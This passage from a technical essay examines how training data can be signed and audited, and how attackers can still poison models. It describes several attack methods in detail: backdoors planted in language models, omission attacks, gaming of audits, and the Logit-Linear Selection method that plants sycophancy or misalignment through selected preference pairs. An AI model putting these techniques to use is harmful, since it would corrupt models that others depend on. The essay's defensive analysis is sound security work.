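Overall accuracy is a poor alarm for simple arithmetic reasons. If a class makes up a share β of the test cases, and the attack changes only the model's answers on that class, then

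fall in accuracy ≤ β

For trucks, the limit is under three percentage points. Dahme states that the limit holds for any attack method, but it fails if the attack also damages other classes.

The results need careful reading, partly because Dahme reports a further run with 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training set contained. The attack may also have done less damage than 95.7% suggests, because the clean model may already have been bad at trucks. It was only about three points more accurate than a model that always answers "car". If it had recognised nearly all the trucks, failing to recognise them after the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but the reported figure did not change. The paper doesn't give the clean model's accuracy on trucks, which would settle the matter. The experiment still makes a good case for checking accuracy class by class, which Dahme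 agrees would expose relabelling. The test labels need protection as well, or an attacker could change them to match the false training labels.

In a second test, Dahme also stamped a small white square on the *spectrograms* of the relabelled trucks. A spectrogram is a picture of the sound, computed from the recording, and the network learns from these pictures. Dahme meant the square as a hidden trigger, but the model classified 94.87% of trucks as cars with or without it. The stamping did not alter the recordings, so signatures on them would all still have verified.

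Dahme's proposed defence therefore covers derived files too. Each stage of the pipeline signs its output before the next stage uses it. Once the spectrograms exist, the system builds a Merkle tree in which the entry, or *leaf*, for recording i is

ℓ_i = SHA-256(id_i ‖ y_i ‖ h_i^wav ‖ h_i^feat)

Here id is the recording's identifier, y is its label, and the last two terms are the hashes of the sound file and the spectrogram. Relabelling one truck recording as a car therefore changes the root. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data, and stops if the result differs from the signed root. The signature uses ML-DSA.

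The identifier and label should have fixed lengths or a separator between them. Otherwise, recording 1 with label 23 and recording 12 with label 3 would both contribute the characters 123. The formula also omits the sensor's own signature, which could be added as a fifth term. A leaf ties a spectrogram to a recording but does not show that the spectrogram was computed from that recording, so an attacker who swaps the spectrogram before the tree is built will get the false one committed.

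### Medical scans between scanner and archive

In 2019, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated an attack on hospital data in transit. Their system, CT-GAN, used a neural network to add or remove signs of lung cancer in CT scans, and the altered scans fooled experienced radiologists. In a penetration test at a working hospital, the team showed that they could intercept and change scans on its network. The attack targeted patients' diagnoses, but an altered scan that reaches the archive can later end up in a training set. If the scanner had signed each scan, checking the signature at the archive would have exposed the change.

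A security specialist quoted by DHInsights said an attacker can modify a scan file on the computer that first processes it, though he was talking about malware hidden in scans rather than false tumours.

DICOM, the standard format for medical images, supports digital signatures. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) lets a technician or physician request a signature when approving an image, so that others can later check that the pixels are the ones that person saw. This would not have stopped CT-GAN, because if the attacker changes the scan on its way to the physician's screen, the physician approves and signs the altered version.

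DICOM's *Explanatory Information* (2024) describes another arrangement, in which the archive signs a document that refers to every object in an examination. It does so after the scanner has reported that it is finished and the archive has determined that the set is complete. This helps detect images that later disappear from the archive. But the archive, too, signs only after the scans have crossed the network.

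The approval profile also allows the outdated hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers can produce two different files with the same hash. An attacker able to prepare both files could get approval for one and substitute the other. Hospitals should pick SHA-256 or a longer hash from the permitted list. A stronger hash would not make the profile's signatures quantum-resistant, because they use RSA.

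Figures on how many hospitals sign their scans are hard to find, and the standard says only that staff "may request" a signature, so the standard's existence is weak evidence that hospitals use them. A buyer should ask whether a particular scanner signs images, with which algorithm, and whether the archive checks the signatures. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the US regulator's final guidance to manufacturers, gives the buyer some support because, according to the trade magazine 24x7, one of its five security objectives is authenticity, which includes integrity. The guidance is about devices, so a hospital assembling a training set needs guidance from another source.

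### Official guidance on signing training data

The NSA guidance of May 2025 is more specific about training data. It recommends that organisations sign the original data and that whoever later revises it sign the revision. The signatures should follow quantum-resistant standards. Organisations should record changes in a signed, append-only ledger, although the agencies accept that some old data may have to be deleted. Before each training run, the system should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the team should abort the run and audit the whole database.

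The guidance's advice to discard any download that fails its hash check does not carry over to sensors. It applies to image collections gathered from the web, where discarding a file is sensible because each image is one of hundreds of millions. The hospital should instead retrieve the original of any record that fails, because discarding failed records would help an attacker to delete them.

In March 2026, New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies in several other countries published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which warns that hashes and signatures check data only against its source and miss any changes made before publication. It adds that more robust methods that track every change since a dataset's creation are still in development.

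### Checking which data trained the model

Suppose the hospital has done all this and published a signed root over its 10,000 records. It then releases a model and states that the model was trained on exactly those records. A C2PA credential can carry that statement, but an outsider still has to trust that it is true, because the trainer could have added a few hundred invented records at training time.

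Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, offer a way to check. A neural network learns through a long series of updates, each of which takes the current *parameters* (the numbers that make up the model), a batch of data and some working memory, and produces new parameters. Their system writes a signed log as the training runs:

1. For each update, it records a short fingerprint of the parameters before and after, a fingerprint of the working memory, and hashes of the batch.
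2. It chains the entries together, so that nobody can change or remove one later without breaking the chain.
3. It picks some updates at random and replays them, to check that this batch really does turn the old parameters into the new ones.

Storing the full parameters at every step would be far too slow, so the system multiplies each table of parameters by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the result to make a fingerprint. Liu and Sharma prove that any change that leaves the fingerprint intact must alter many parameters, which makes a replay more likely to catch it.

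In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system replayed 1% of updates. If each update has an independent 1% chance of being replayed, an attacker who puts false records into 300 updates escapes detection with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. An attacker who needs only one update escapes 99% of the time, so the method is much better at catching poison spread over many updates than poison confined to one. The system detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty at the levels that earlier research had found necessary for effective poisoning. The tests used language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. These figures come from training split between two processors, where much of the extra work can be done while the processors are communicating. A hospital training on one processor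 should expect a larger slowdown.

In the fast version, the trainer, who may be the attacker, runs the logging software on their own machine, and the software contains the secrets that make the log valid. Liu and Sharma disguise the code and assume that the trainer can neither extract those secrets nor imitate the code. This assumption is unusual because an ordinary signature scheme never gives the attacker the private key. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead, but they chose disguised code because it is faster.

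The log covers the batches as the model received them, after resampling and de-identification. To connect the log to the monitors, the hospital has to commit to the processed records and keep the link from each one back to its signed original. An outsider with access to the data can then check that the log contains nothing from outside the commitment and that every committed record appears in the log. The second check would reveal that somebody had dropped 900 arrhythmia records after the root was published, but it could not reveal an earlier deletion.

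### Committing before the audit

Even perfect proof of which data trained a model does not show that the model works, so an auditor will also want to test it. Luck and colleagues showed in July 2026 that such a test can fail completely if events happen in the wrong order. In their scenario, the attacker is the organisation that trains the model. It wants to keep the model secret, so it uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model does well on the auditor's test records.

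If the trainer sees the audit records first, it can build a training set that includes each one with its correct label. For every measurement in a record, it also adds two near-copies with the wrong label, one with that measurement slightly higher and one with it slightly lower. A *decision tree*, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, trained on this set learns to answer correctly on the audit records and wrongly almost everywhere around them. In one experiment, such a model scored over 99% on the audit and under 30% on fresh data from the same source.

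The trainer never cheats during training, so a log like Liu and Sharma's would pass. Comparing the training data statistically with the audit data does not reliably help either, because the trainer can add extra copies of the audit records so that standard tests can't distinguish the two sets. Luck and colleagues examined nine published auditing schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, often because the schemes allowed public test sets or did not specify when the trainer had to commit. Most of the experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary.

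The remedy is for the trainer to publish a commitment to the finished model before anyone draws the audit records. If the audit also concerns the training data, the commitment must cover that too. The auditor then samples fresh records, and the trainer proves how the committed model performs on them. Luck and colleagues calculate how many records this takes. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and, to allow for chance, passes any model with up to 7% errors on 10,000 fresh records. A model that meets the 5% target will fail less than once in a thousand audits, and a model whose true error rate is above 9% will pass less than once in a thousand.

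Signed records would make this attack harder, because no monitor has signed the invented near-copies. Luck and colleagues suggest a similar defence against a related attack on privacy guarantees, in which the trainer duplicates certain people's records. Each person would sign their record with a separate key, and the trainer would prove that every record verifies under a different key. They leave an efficient version to future work. On the ward, the equivalent proof would show that every training record derives from a distinct record signed by a registered monitor. The trainer would then have to work with genuine records, though it could still choose which ones to use.

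The auditor also needs evidence of the order of events. Signers can write any date they like, but a public ledger of the kind VAMP uses preserves the order of publication. The hospital can post the root of its dataset and then its commitment to the model, and the auditor can wait until both have appeared before collecting test records. Once the trainer has seen those records, the auditor cannot reuse them for the next model.

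## False records with valid signatures

Training records can be false even when all of them provably came from registered monitors. A *false signed record* has a valid signature, but its content does not match the world. Such records can arise in at least seven ways, which call for different remedies.

| Route | On the ward | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Staged scene | Someone connects the electrodes to a device that imitates a heartbeat | A second kind of sensor on the same patient |
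| Disturbed or moved sensor | Someone loosens an electrode or swaps two patients' leads | Comparison with other sensors |
| Device signs outside data | A firmware flaw lets monitor 7 sign a file from a memory card | Signing on the sensor chip |
| Stolen key | A thief signs invented records on a laptop | Keys that never leave the chip, and dated revocation |
| Lying contributor | A technician signs invented readings | A second person's signature |
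| Labelling error | A cardiologist signs "normal" in good faith on an arrhythmia | Several labellers per record |
| Replay | Someone submits a record from March as if it were from June | Signed times and fresh tokens |

### Staged scenes and disturbed sensors

Disturbing a sensor can take little skill. In 2018 a Chinese court convicted sixteen people of tampering with six air-quality stations in the city of Linfen. They had blocked the samplers and sprayed them with water to lower the pollution readings. The instruments still measured whatever air reached them, so if they had signed their readings, every false reading would have had a valid signature.

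A polluter could also change the air that the sensors measure. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, describes a hypothetical regulator that puts signed gas sensors around factories and trains a model to learn which chemicals harm air quality. A factory manager releases a harmful chemical beside the sensors on days when the city's air is clean. The readings are accurate, but the model learns that the chemical is harmless.

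Camera makers have begun to check for the easiest kind of staging, which is photographing an image on a screen. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the company's cameras can verify that they photographed a three-dimensional subject. The service covers only still images. Actors or a model building would presumably pass this check, because they are three-dimensional too.

### The Nikon certificates

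In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera, mainly for news organisations and others who need to show that their pictures are authentic. Just over a week later the company confirmed a flaw found by the photographer Adam Horshack, in which one shooting mode would sign image data the camera had not captured. Horshack first got a valid signature on a picture from a second camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed picture was a digital copy of the original file, so he did not need to stage anything in front of the lens.

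Nikon suspended the service and then revoked every certificate it had issued. In a notice reprinted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, it warned customers that the credentials on their existing photographs "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their proof too because the flaw had existed from the first day, so there were no earlier records that were still safe, as there would be after a theft. If all twenty monitors on the ward run the same firmware, one such flaw would put all 10,000 records in doubt.

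Revocation also had gaps. A camera kept its certificate and could go on signing if its owner never reconnected it to Nikon's online service. The usual checking tools could look up revoked certificates but did not do so by default, so the pug picture still passed until Horshack switched the check on. A hospital should test its software with a revoked key before relying on revocation.

A year later the service was still disabled, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists no fix among the changes in the camera's October 2026 firmware.

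### Stolen keys, replays and human contributors

Nikon also had trouble with an earlier signing system. In 2011 the Russian security company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the signing key from a Nikon camera and used it to sign doctored photographs, which Nikon's software accepted as authentic. Anyone who has the key can sign false images without using the camera.

The best-known replay of sensor data was carried out by the Stuxnet worm, which damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. According to the security analyst Ralph Langner, the worm recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them in a loop during the attack. Those readings were unsigned, and the worm used them to deceive the plant's control system and operators, not to poison a training set. Signed timestamps would expose copied records, because each copy would still carry its original time. They would not help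 if the attacker replayed the signal itself, for instance by feeding a recorded heartbeat into the monitor's electrodes, because the monitor would sign the old heartbeat with the current time and token.

Authorized contributors can also supply bad data. Baracaldo and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began to post offensive messages after users sent it offensive phrases. Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours. Signatures would not have helped, because the users really had sent those phrases.

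Labellers also make honest mistakes. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets were wrong. Deliberate tampering is even harder to spot. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 kinds of poisoning attack. When the attacker had altered the image slightly and left the correct label in place, the annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images, all of which would have carried valid signatures if the annotators had signed each image they approved.

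### How few false records an attacker may need

An attacker with only one signer may still be able to poison a large dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a small number of poisoned documents can be enough for language models. They planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more clean text, as developers normally do.

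The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. When it worked, the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

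Gibberish is a fairly simple behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that developers normally give a model before release. Later evidence is mixed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors survived clean further training when poison made up 0.1% of the initial training text, more strongly in larger models. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

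We can't assume the figure of 250 applies to heart monitors, because the data and the models are different. A safer conclusion is that size alone does not protect a dataset from poisoning. Monitor 7 alone signs 500 records, so a hospital has reason to care how many records any one signer can contribute, whatever percentage of the dataset they make up.

### Insiders in health care

In a signed system, a hospital insider may hold a valid key. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) points out that radiology technicians, laboratory staff and data analysts can all add training data in their ordinary work. The paper draws on 41 security studies and builds eight attack scenarios.

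The measured figures come from the earlier laboratory studies, where 100 to 500 poisoned samples were typically enough for success rates of 60% or more, and 70% to 95% for one common type of image model. Most of the experiments used standard benchmarks, not hospital data. Some of the sourcing is also imprecise. The figures for language models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters are attributed to a 2023 paper, but that range of sizes matches the 2025 experiments by Souly and colleagues. The original studies are a safer source for any particular number.

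The paper's material on hospitals themselves is all hypothetical, including the case in which an insider adds 250 poisoned images to a set of a million and a radiology model begins to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. The estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice an attack is expert judgement, as are the projections of harm to patients. The proposed defence, running several different models and investigating unusual patterns of disagreement between them, has not been tested against these attacks.

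An attacker could pay 200 to 500 people to visit clinics and describe scripted symptoms, although there is no evidence that anyone has tried this. Each record would be an accurate account of what a real person told a real doctor, and the clinic could sign it in good faith. Better key handling would not help, because the patients would supply the false information themselves, without compromising any device or employee.

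### What signatures still contribute

One intruder can invent any number of unsigned records in the names of all twenty monitors, but needs control of a signer for each name if the files must be signed. If the hospital also accepts only one record per monitor per hour, an intruder who controls monitor 7 can add at most 500 false records, or 5% of the dataset.

Once somebody discovers the fraud, the hospital can use monitor 7's public key to identify those 500 records, remove them and retrain the model. This works only if each processed record is still linked to its signer. Some of the 500 records may be genuine, so removing them all could also discard good data. If arrhythmias are spread evenly across the ward, the hospital would lose about 50 of its 1,000 arrhythmia records.

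### Testing each source's effect on the model

Before the hospital can remove a bad signer, it has to find one. Baracaldo and colleagues, at the computer company IBM, use the recorded origin of each item to search for bad sources before the model goes into service. They assume that poison clusters by source, because an attacker can rarely reach every sensor. Their method works best when the hospital also has some records it trusts, perhaps from monitors that staff watched throughout:

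1. Group the other records by source, for example by monitor.
2. Train one model on all the groups and another on all of them except monitor 7's.
3. Compare the two models' accuracy on the trusted records.
4. Remove monitor 7's records if the model does better without them by more than a set threshold.

To set the threshold, they repeat the comparison with groups of trusted records, which shows how much accuracy changes when an honest group is missing. If those changes have mean μ and standard deviation s, they remove group g when

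accuracy without g − accuracy with g > μ + s

If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest groups will exceed this threshold by chance, or about three honest monitors out of twenty on the ward. Fewer would exceed a higher threshold, but more poisoned data would get through.

Grouping records by monitor makes weak effects visible. One false record among 10,000 hardly changes a model, but 500 from the same monitor may. Grouping also reduces the number of comparisons the hospital needs from 10,000 to twenty.

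In simulations with ten devices and 300 trusted records, the method improved the model even when seven of the devices sent poisoned data. But it needs enough trusted data, and in another simulation with ten honest devices and two bad ones, it began to help only at about 100 trusted records.

If the hospital trusts none of its records, it must test the monitors against one another. It splits each monitor's records into training and test sets. When it examines monitor 7, it leaves that monitor's records out of both sets so they can't distort the monitor's own evaluation. This version did better than no defence only when fewer than a quarter of the devices were bad, although the paper's discussion of related work describes it as still helping at 25%.

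Two bad devices can also protect each other from detection. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated a model that divides records into two classes at a single value of x, which should be 0. Device A sent false records at x = 5 and device B sent them at x = 2.5. Together, these records moved the dividing point to 4.54. Leaving out A's records moved it back towards 0, but the model's output then conflicted with B's false records in the test data. Measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, so A looked like an honest device whose data improved the model. If B's records were placed slightly differently, they could instead make an honest device look bad and get that device's data thrown out.

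B itself is still detectable, so the remedy is to recheck the other devices each time one turns out to be bad. With twenty monitors, this could raise the number of checks from 20 to about 400.

All these tests used simulated devices and simple classifiers, and the method can find only damage that shows up in its accuracy measure. Dahme's relabelled trucks left overall accuracy unchanged, so a hospital should compare accuracy on arrhythmias separately. Even that comparison would miss a backdoor if no trusted record contained the trigger. Grouping records by monitor also won't isolate a dishonest labeller who works across the whole ward, so the hospital would have to repeat the test with records grouped by labeller, and perhaps also by firmware version and month.

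### Comparing sensors and using verified examples

Some false readings can be detected without retraining, by comparing sensors that should give similar readings. An air monitor that somebody has sprayed should read lower than one a street away. A heart monitor can be checked against a finger sensor on the same patient, which should show roughly the same pulse, but not against monitors on other patients.

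This check fails when the attacker reaches all the sensors in an area. It can also flag a true reading as false, such as when there is smoke from a fire beside one monitor. It is better to investigate a disagreement than to delete outliers automatically, which would remove the rare events that a model may need to learn. The expected relationship must also come from a reliable source. Shinohara and colleagues' proof shows that no test on the dataset alone is dependable when engineers have to learn that relationship from the suspect data.

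SAGE, a method that Han and colleagues published in October 2026, starts instead from a few examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. It targets attacks that alter an image slightly and leave its label correct. If the images are signed, an attacker would have to alter them before signing, perhaps through a flaw like Nikon's.

The method first trains a neural network on a separate set of images, so that the network places similar pictures close together. It then compares each suspect image i with every verified example j and calculates a poison score:

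score_i = Σ_j g_j · exp(τ · sim_ij) / Σ_j exp(τ · sim_ij)

Here sim_ij is the similarity between images i and j, and g_j is 1 if image j is a verified poison and 0 if it is verified clean. The number τ controls how much more the closest examples count. The score is a weighted share of poisons among the verified examples, and SAGE removes the image if its score reaches 0.5.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, using just 22 verified examples, two clean ones from each class and two poisons. Against three attacks that aim to get one chosen image misclassified, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence. But 35% to 51% of the images SAGE removed were clean. It removed at most 2% of the dataset in total, though on the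 ward even a small loss could matter if it fell mostly on arrhythmias.

SAGE did less well against backdoors, lowering their success rate on triggered images from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisons, but this still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when Han and colleagues picked the verified clean examples at random, compared with about 200 when they picked them evenly from each class. A hospital using a similar method should therefore verify some arrhythmias as well as normal rhythms. Signatures could also help it find poisoned records to verify, by showing which records came from a monitor known to have been compromised.

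Han and colleagues did not test SAGE on medical images, where they warn it may do worse. They also did not test it against an attacker who deliberately makes the poisons unlike one another, or with a poison wrongly verified as clean. Such a mistake can be serious, since an earlier detector they cite, which relied on 100 supposedly clean images, did worse than chance when just one was poisoned.

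## Attacks that only leave out genuine records

An attacker needs a stolen key, a staged scene or a dishonest contributor to get a false record into a signed dataset. An *omission attack* needs none of these, because it poisons the model solely by leaving out genuine records.

Suppose the hospital classifies heart traces by the three-nearest-neighbour method, which finds the three training records most similar to a new trace and takes a majority vote of their labels. For one particular patient, the five most similar records have these labels, nearest first, where A means arrhythmia and B means normal:

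A, A, B, B, B

Two of the three nearest records are labelled A (arrhythmia) and one is labelled B (normal), so the model correctly outputs an arrhythmia by majority vote. If the attacker deletes one of the two A records, the nearest three become A, B and B, and the model outputs a normal rhythm. Every remaining record is still genuine, correctly labelled and validly signed.

Deleting one arrhythmia record is harder to notice than deleting hundreds, because the count falls only from 1,000 to 999 and the model's answers change only for traces close to the missing record. However, the attacker has to know roughly what the targeted patient's trace will look like and which records resemble it.

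### Choosing which records to remove

An early study of such attacks is Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021), in *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*. In each trial the attacker picks one test case that the model gets right and tries to make the model give it a chosen wrong label. From a training set of n records, the attacker may remove at most √n, which means 20 out of 400, or 100 out of the ward's 10,000. The paper compares three ways of choosing them:

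- **Nearest neighbours:** remove the records most similar to the target, skipping any that already have the label the attacker wants.
- **Greedy:** retrain the model once for each record, leaving that record out. Delete the one whose absence does most to lower the model's confidence in the right answer, then start again.
- **Genetic:** start with random sets of records to delete, test each set by training a model, and combine and mutate the best sets over many rounds.

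The nearest-neighbour method takes little computation, and for simple models it requires no training runs. The greedy method needs about 7,800 training runs to choose 20 records out of 400. Choosing 100 out of 10,000 on the ward would take nearly a million.

When the attacker knew exactly which model they were attacking (a *white-box* attack), the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time in eight of the nine leading results. In one experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, removing 20 of 400 images made a small neural network misclassify the chosen digit every time. Attacks on a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative succeeded in 80% of trials. Overall accuracy hardly changed in any of the experiments.

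The attacks succeeded much less often when the attacker had to guess the model's details (a *black-box* attack). On CIFAR-10, the image set on which Han and colleagues tested SAGE, the nearest-neighbour method succeeded against three image networks 14%, 15% and 25% of the time. Other poisoning attacks had averaged 8.5% against the first two in an earlier benchmark. The elaborate methods' success rates also fell further. On the MNIST digits, the genetic method fell from 100% to 27% when the attacker's practice network had 8 neurons per layer and the real one had 16. The simple nearest-neighbour method succeeded 45% of the time against the same kind of network.

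Barash and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why removing records would affect an accurate learner. The attacker draws a region around the target and removes every record in it that has the target's true label. Suppose the remaining records in the region, which all have the attacker's label, make up 3% of the data, and the learner errs on fewer than 2% of cases like those it trained on. If it never assigned the attacker's label in the region, it would be wrong on 3% of cases, so it must assign that label in at least part of the region. The proof does not show that the target lies in that part.

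The training sets were small, and the attacker could remove 5% of the 400 images in the digit experiments and 2% of the 2,500 in the CIFAR-10 ones. Large datasets often contain many near-duplicates of any one record, and an attacker might have to remove them all. Barash and colleagues point out that a victim who knows how large the dataset should be may notice the attack. On the ward, comparing the number of records with the schedule would immediately reveal that twenty were missing.

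Even the black-box attacker in these experiments could read the whole training set. Encrypting records between the monitor and the training run would therefore help, because an attacker who can delete files but not read them cannot tell which ones resemble the target. They could still delete files by monitor or by hour if the file names include those details.

### How few observations decide a result

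Statisticians have studied the same weakness without an attacker in mind. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) look for the smallest share of observations whose removal would reverse a study's conclusion, for example by turning a positive effect negative. They are concerned with ordinary data loss, such as when interviewers cannot find someone or an answer gets garbled in processing, but an attacker can use the same calculation to decide which records to withhold.

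Trying every subset is hopeless. There are over a billion ways to drop four observations from 400, and at one second per analysis, checking them would take more than 33 years. The metric uses calculus instead. Give every observation n a weight w_n, which is 1 if the analyst keeps it and 0 if not, and let φ be the result of interest. The *influence* ψ_n is the rate at which φ changes as w_n moves away from 1. For any small set of dropped observations,

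φ(w) ≈ φ(1) + Σ_n (w_n − 1) · ψ_n

so dropping observation n lowers the result by about ψ_n. To push a result down as far as possible, the analyst sorts the observations by influence and drops those with the largest positive values. The analyst then repeats the real analysis once without them. If the conclusion reverses, it is fragile, however rough the approximation was.

Broderick and colleagues found that removing one observation out of 16,500 from a study of microcredit in Mexico could reverse the sign of the estimated average effect on household profit. In a large trial of the Medicaid health programme in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse the sign of the effect on certain health outcomes. Other findings they examined held even after the removal of 5% or even 10% of the sample.

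Collecting more data does not remove this fragility. Suppose a million temperature readings show an average change of +0.05 degrees and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The standard error is 0.002, so the average is 25 standard errors above zero, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence of a rise. But the highest 1% of the readings average about 5.4 degrees, and leaving them out brings the overall average slightly below zero. A larger dataset has a smaller standard error, but the share of readings an attacker must leave out to hide the rise stays the same, because it depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread of individual readings.

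The approximation scores each observation as if all the others stayed, so it can miss pairs that act together. If two extreme readings side by side both tilt a fitted line, removing either one changes little because the other still tilts it. Both get low scores, even though removing both would change the line substantially. Jenny Huang, Broderick and colleagues showed in 2024 that several such approximations can miss fragile results even in ordinary linear regression. A greedy search, which removes one observation, recalculates and repeats, passed their tests.

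A failed search does not prove that a result is safe, because the search may have missed a damaging subset. In 2022, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi published algorithms that can sometimes prove that a result is safe for regressions with only a few variables. The influence calculation requires a result that changes smoothly with the weights, so it suits regressions better than a three-nearest-neighbour vote.

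### Selecting a hidden trait

An attacker who can discard most of a dataset can give a language model a general tendency that appears in none of the remaining records. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for this, Logit-Linear Selection (LLS).

It works on *preference pairs*, which developers use to make models more helpful. Each pair has a prompt p, a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. A common training method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

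The attacker first describes the desired trait in a *system prompt* s, a standing instruction to a model, such as one telling it to love owls. A selector model then gives every pair the score

w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

where P is the probability that the selector gives to an answer. The first bracket measures how much the selector favours the preferred answer when it has the instruction, and the second measures the same without it. Take a pair about tax forms. If the selector finds the preferred answer twice as likely as the rejected one without the owl instruction, and three times as likely with it, the score is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. Nothing in the pair need mention an owl.

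The rest is filtering:

1. Divide each score by the length of the answers, so that long answers do not dominate.
2. Throw away pairs with negative scores.
3. Throw away pairs that openly concern the trait.
4. Keep the highest-scoring fraction of what remains.

The victim trains a *student* model on these pairs without a system prompt, and the student tends to behave as if it had one.

The explanation rests on an observed regularity in language models. To a good approximation, there are vectors φ(s) for every system prompt and ψ(p, r) for every prompt and answer such that

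log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. About 10,000 dimensions capture most of the structure. If ∅ stands for the empty system prompt, the difference v = φ(s) − φ(∅) is the direction in which the instruction pushes the model, and the score becomes

w ≈ ⟨v, ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)⟩

A high score therefore means that training on the pair pushes the student slightly in the direction v. These small pushes add up. If each of 25,000 pairs pushes the student 0.01 units along v and one unit in a random direction, the pushes along v total 250 units, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave about 158.

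*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) states the matching theorem informally. If the selector is close to the student's starting model and the vector approximation holds, then under mild conditions any student that fits the selected pairs well will shift its preferences in a way that correlates with the system prompt's effect. The theorem does not guarantee that the student will fully copy the behaviour.

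Checking the records individually therefore does not help. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes on the method, explain that each selected pair can look harmless while the whole selection has a strong combined direction. If annotators had signed every pair, all the signatures would verify, and a second annotator reviewing them would find nothing to correct.

### How well the trait carries over to other models

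Shetty describes experiments on Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the selector. The researchers kept the highest-scoring tenth of the pairs and tested three kinds of trait. To test a preference for an animal, they removed every pair that named the animal, then counted how often the student mentioned it in 1,000 answers to general questions. One student, asked about household budgets, warned of "the elephant in the bushes". To test a change of language, they kept only English pairs and counted replies in the target language. To test misalignment, they used a system prompt that described an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity, and another language model judged the replies.

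According to *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the same selected subset worked on models with different architectures. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model the victim will train. In earlier work, by contrast, a model with a hidden trait wrote number sequences used to train a student model, and the trait rarely passed to the student if its base model differed from the first model's.

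In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) repeated the attack with a selector of only 1 billion parameters. From 740,000 Tulu pairs, they picked 25,000 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and another 25,000 for misalignment. They then trained five students, four of them unrelated to the selector. The selected pairs strengthened the intended trait compared with the untrained models and with models trained on 25,000 random pairs. To measure sycophancy, they asked 500 factual questions and compared each student's accuracy when the user suggested a right answer with its accuracy when the user suggested a wrong one.

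How strongly the trait takes hold also depends on how the victim trains. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, applied LLS to four other public preference datasets, again with owls as the trait:

| Dataset | Pairs scored | Pairs kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 1,550,000 | 37,209 | 2.4% |
| SHP | 327,976 | 15,000 | 4.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 112,878 | 14,995 | 13.3% |
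| OpenAssistant | 32,939 | 13,978 | 42.4% |

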